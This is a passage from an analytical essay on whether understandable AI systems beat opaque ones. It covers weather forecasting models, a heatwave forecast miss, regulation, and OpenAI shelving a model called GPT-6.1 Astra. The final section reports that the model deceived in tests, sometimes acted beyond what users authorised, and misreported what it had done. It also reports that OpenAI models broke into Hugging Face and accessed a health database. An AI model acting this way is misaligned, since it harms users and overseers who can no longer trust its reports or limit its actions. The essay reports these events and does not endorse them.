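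All of these learned models depend on physics-based modelling. They were trained on reconstructions of past weather that ECMWF makes by combining observations with its physics-based model, and they usually start each forecast from an estimate of current conditions made the same way. A weather service that dropped the physics-based model would lose part of what the learned models need. This may change, because the first models that forecast directly from observations have appeared. According to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), the record study's team proposes adding simulated extreme events to the training data, among other remedies.

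### An understood model that was confidently wrong

On 19 July 2022 London was hotter than on any July day in the 1979–2017 data. Four and a half days ahead, the physics-based ensemble and the learned one, WeatherGen, gave similar forecasts. As the day approached, the physics-based runs clustered at temperatures that were too low. At 36 hours and again 12 hours ahead, all 50 runs were cooler than the temperature London reached, so the physics-based ensemble, taken literally, gave that temperature no chance. WeatherGen still gave temperatures near it a substantial probability.

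One such miss would mean little, because even if the truth were equally likely to hold any rank among the runs, it would lie above all 50 about once in 51 forecasts. But in 2022 observations lay above every run far more often than below every run. At short range, the spread of the runs was only about 65–70% of what it should have been given their typical error.

The London error has the same effect as misspecification, although Wessel and colleagues don't trace it to a particular assumption. The ensemble gave too little probability to the temperatures that occurred, and more runs would mostly have added forecasts that were too cool. Physicists understand this model's equations far better than anyone understands a neural network, but that understanding did not give the model a better worst case.

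Understanding did help with the repair. The statistical correction uses a three-line formula to shift the ensemble's average and adjust its spread, so people can see what it does and why it overshoots. It removed most of the complete misses, but the corrected ensemble predicted about 40% more records than occurred. The formula assumes a bell curve, which the researchers think gives too much probability to record heat.

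### Who chooses the system and who bears the harm

The usual argument for premise 4 is about competition. A company that adopts a weaker system does worse work or pays more for it, and loses customers to rivals with stronger ones. A country may likewise fear falling behind other countries. Russell himself gave the senators reasons to expect this pressure. He put the value of general-purpose AI at about 14 quadrillion dollars and compared it to a magnet that pulls harder as developers get closer. He also thought developers were unlikely to abandon large language models soon, because investors were putting billions of dollars a month into them.

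The argument is strongest when the people who choose a system don't pay for its failures. Take an invented case in which a general system is worth $10 per use and fails once in 10,000 uses, while an explicit system is worth $7 and fails once in 100,000. If each failure costs $50,000, the expected values are:

- general system = 10 − 50,000 ÷ 10,000 = $5
- explicit system = 7 − 50,000 ÷ 100,000 = $6.50

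The explicit system is the better choice whenever a failure costs more than about $33,000. But if somebody else bears that cost, the company compares $10 with $7 and picks the general system, however much harm it does. The example also assumes that the explicit system fails less often, which the London forecast shows is not guaranteed.

Regulation can keep a system off the market until it is safe enough, whatever its other merits. A weaker system that met the safety requirements would then compete only with others that also met them. Russell points to nuclear power, aviation, medicines and sandwiches, where providers have to show that a product meets safety criteria before they can sell it. If they can't, he says, "so be it". He wants the same for AI, with licences for providers, a new agency, and the removal from the market of systems that violate basic requirements.

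Such a rule would not automatically favour well-founded AI. Regulators approve medicines on the evidence of trials, even when nobody fully knows how a drug works, and an opaque AI system could qualify too if its test results were good enough. Russell also concedes that nobody can yet write a criterion that would exclude only the systems that threaten humanity's existence. Engineers have no accepted template for safe AI like the one they have for standard nuclear reactors. Well-founded AI might eventually supply one, but until it does, regulators can't require it.

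Understanding how a system works matters most where the permitted failure rate is too low to confirm by testing. Aviation regulators generally expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the earlier calculation, demonstrating this through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers instead argue from the design, working out how each part can fail and how failures combine. They can't do this for a neural network whose parts have no known meaning, so they could choose a readable system for such a job despite its lower average score. Its designers would still have to show that their model of the failures was right.

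### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in the company's own tests. It sometimes went beyond what users had authorised without asking, and in some tests it did not accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety.

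Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the new model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Persistence makes a model more useful, so the company held back a system that was better in at least one respect because it behaved worse in others. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

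The decision counts against the strongest form of premise 4, in which developers always release the most capable system they have. OpenAI made it after months of scrutiny, during which its models had broken into the developer platform Hugging Face and accessed an Australian health database. A company under less scrutiny, or further behind its rivals, might have chosen differently. No law required the decision, and OpenAI can reverse it once a later version passes the tests.

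OpenAI, not its customers, chose a safer product over a stronger one, so the choice is almost no evidence of demand for Russell's kind of system. Customers still had GPT-6 Astra, which is among the strongest models available and as opaque as the stronger product. Because the tests measured behaviour, OpenAI's obvious next step is to train the same kind of model until it passes them, which it can do without anyone understanding how the model works.

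A better test of demand would be a customer who chose a readable system despite its lower average performance. The nuclear test ban organisation's adoption of NET-VISA doesn't qualify, because NET-VISA was more accurate than the program it replaced. Weather services come closer. They still run physics-based models, even though learned models perform better on average, but they also need the physics-based models to supply data to the learned ones.
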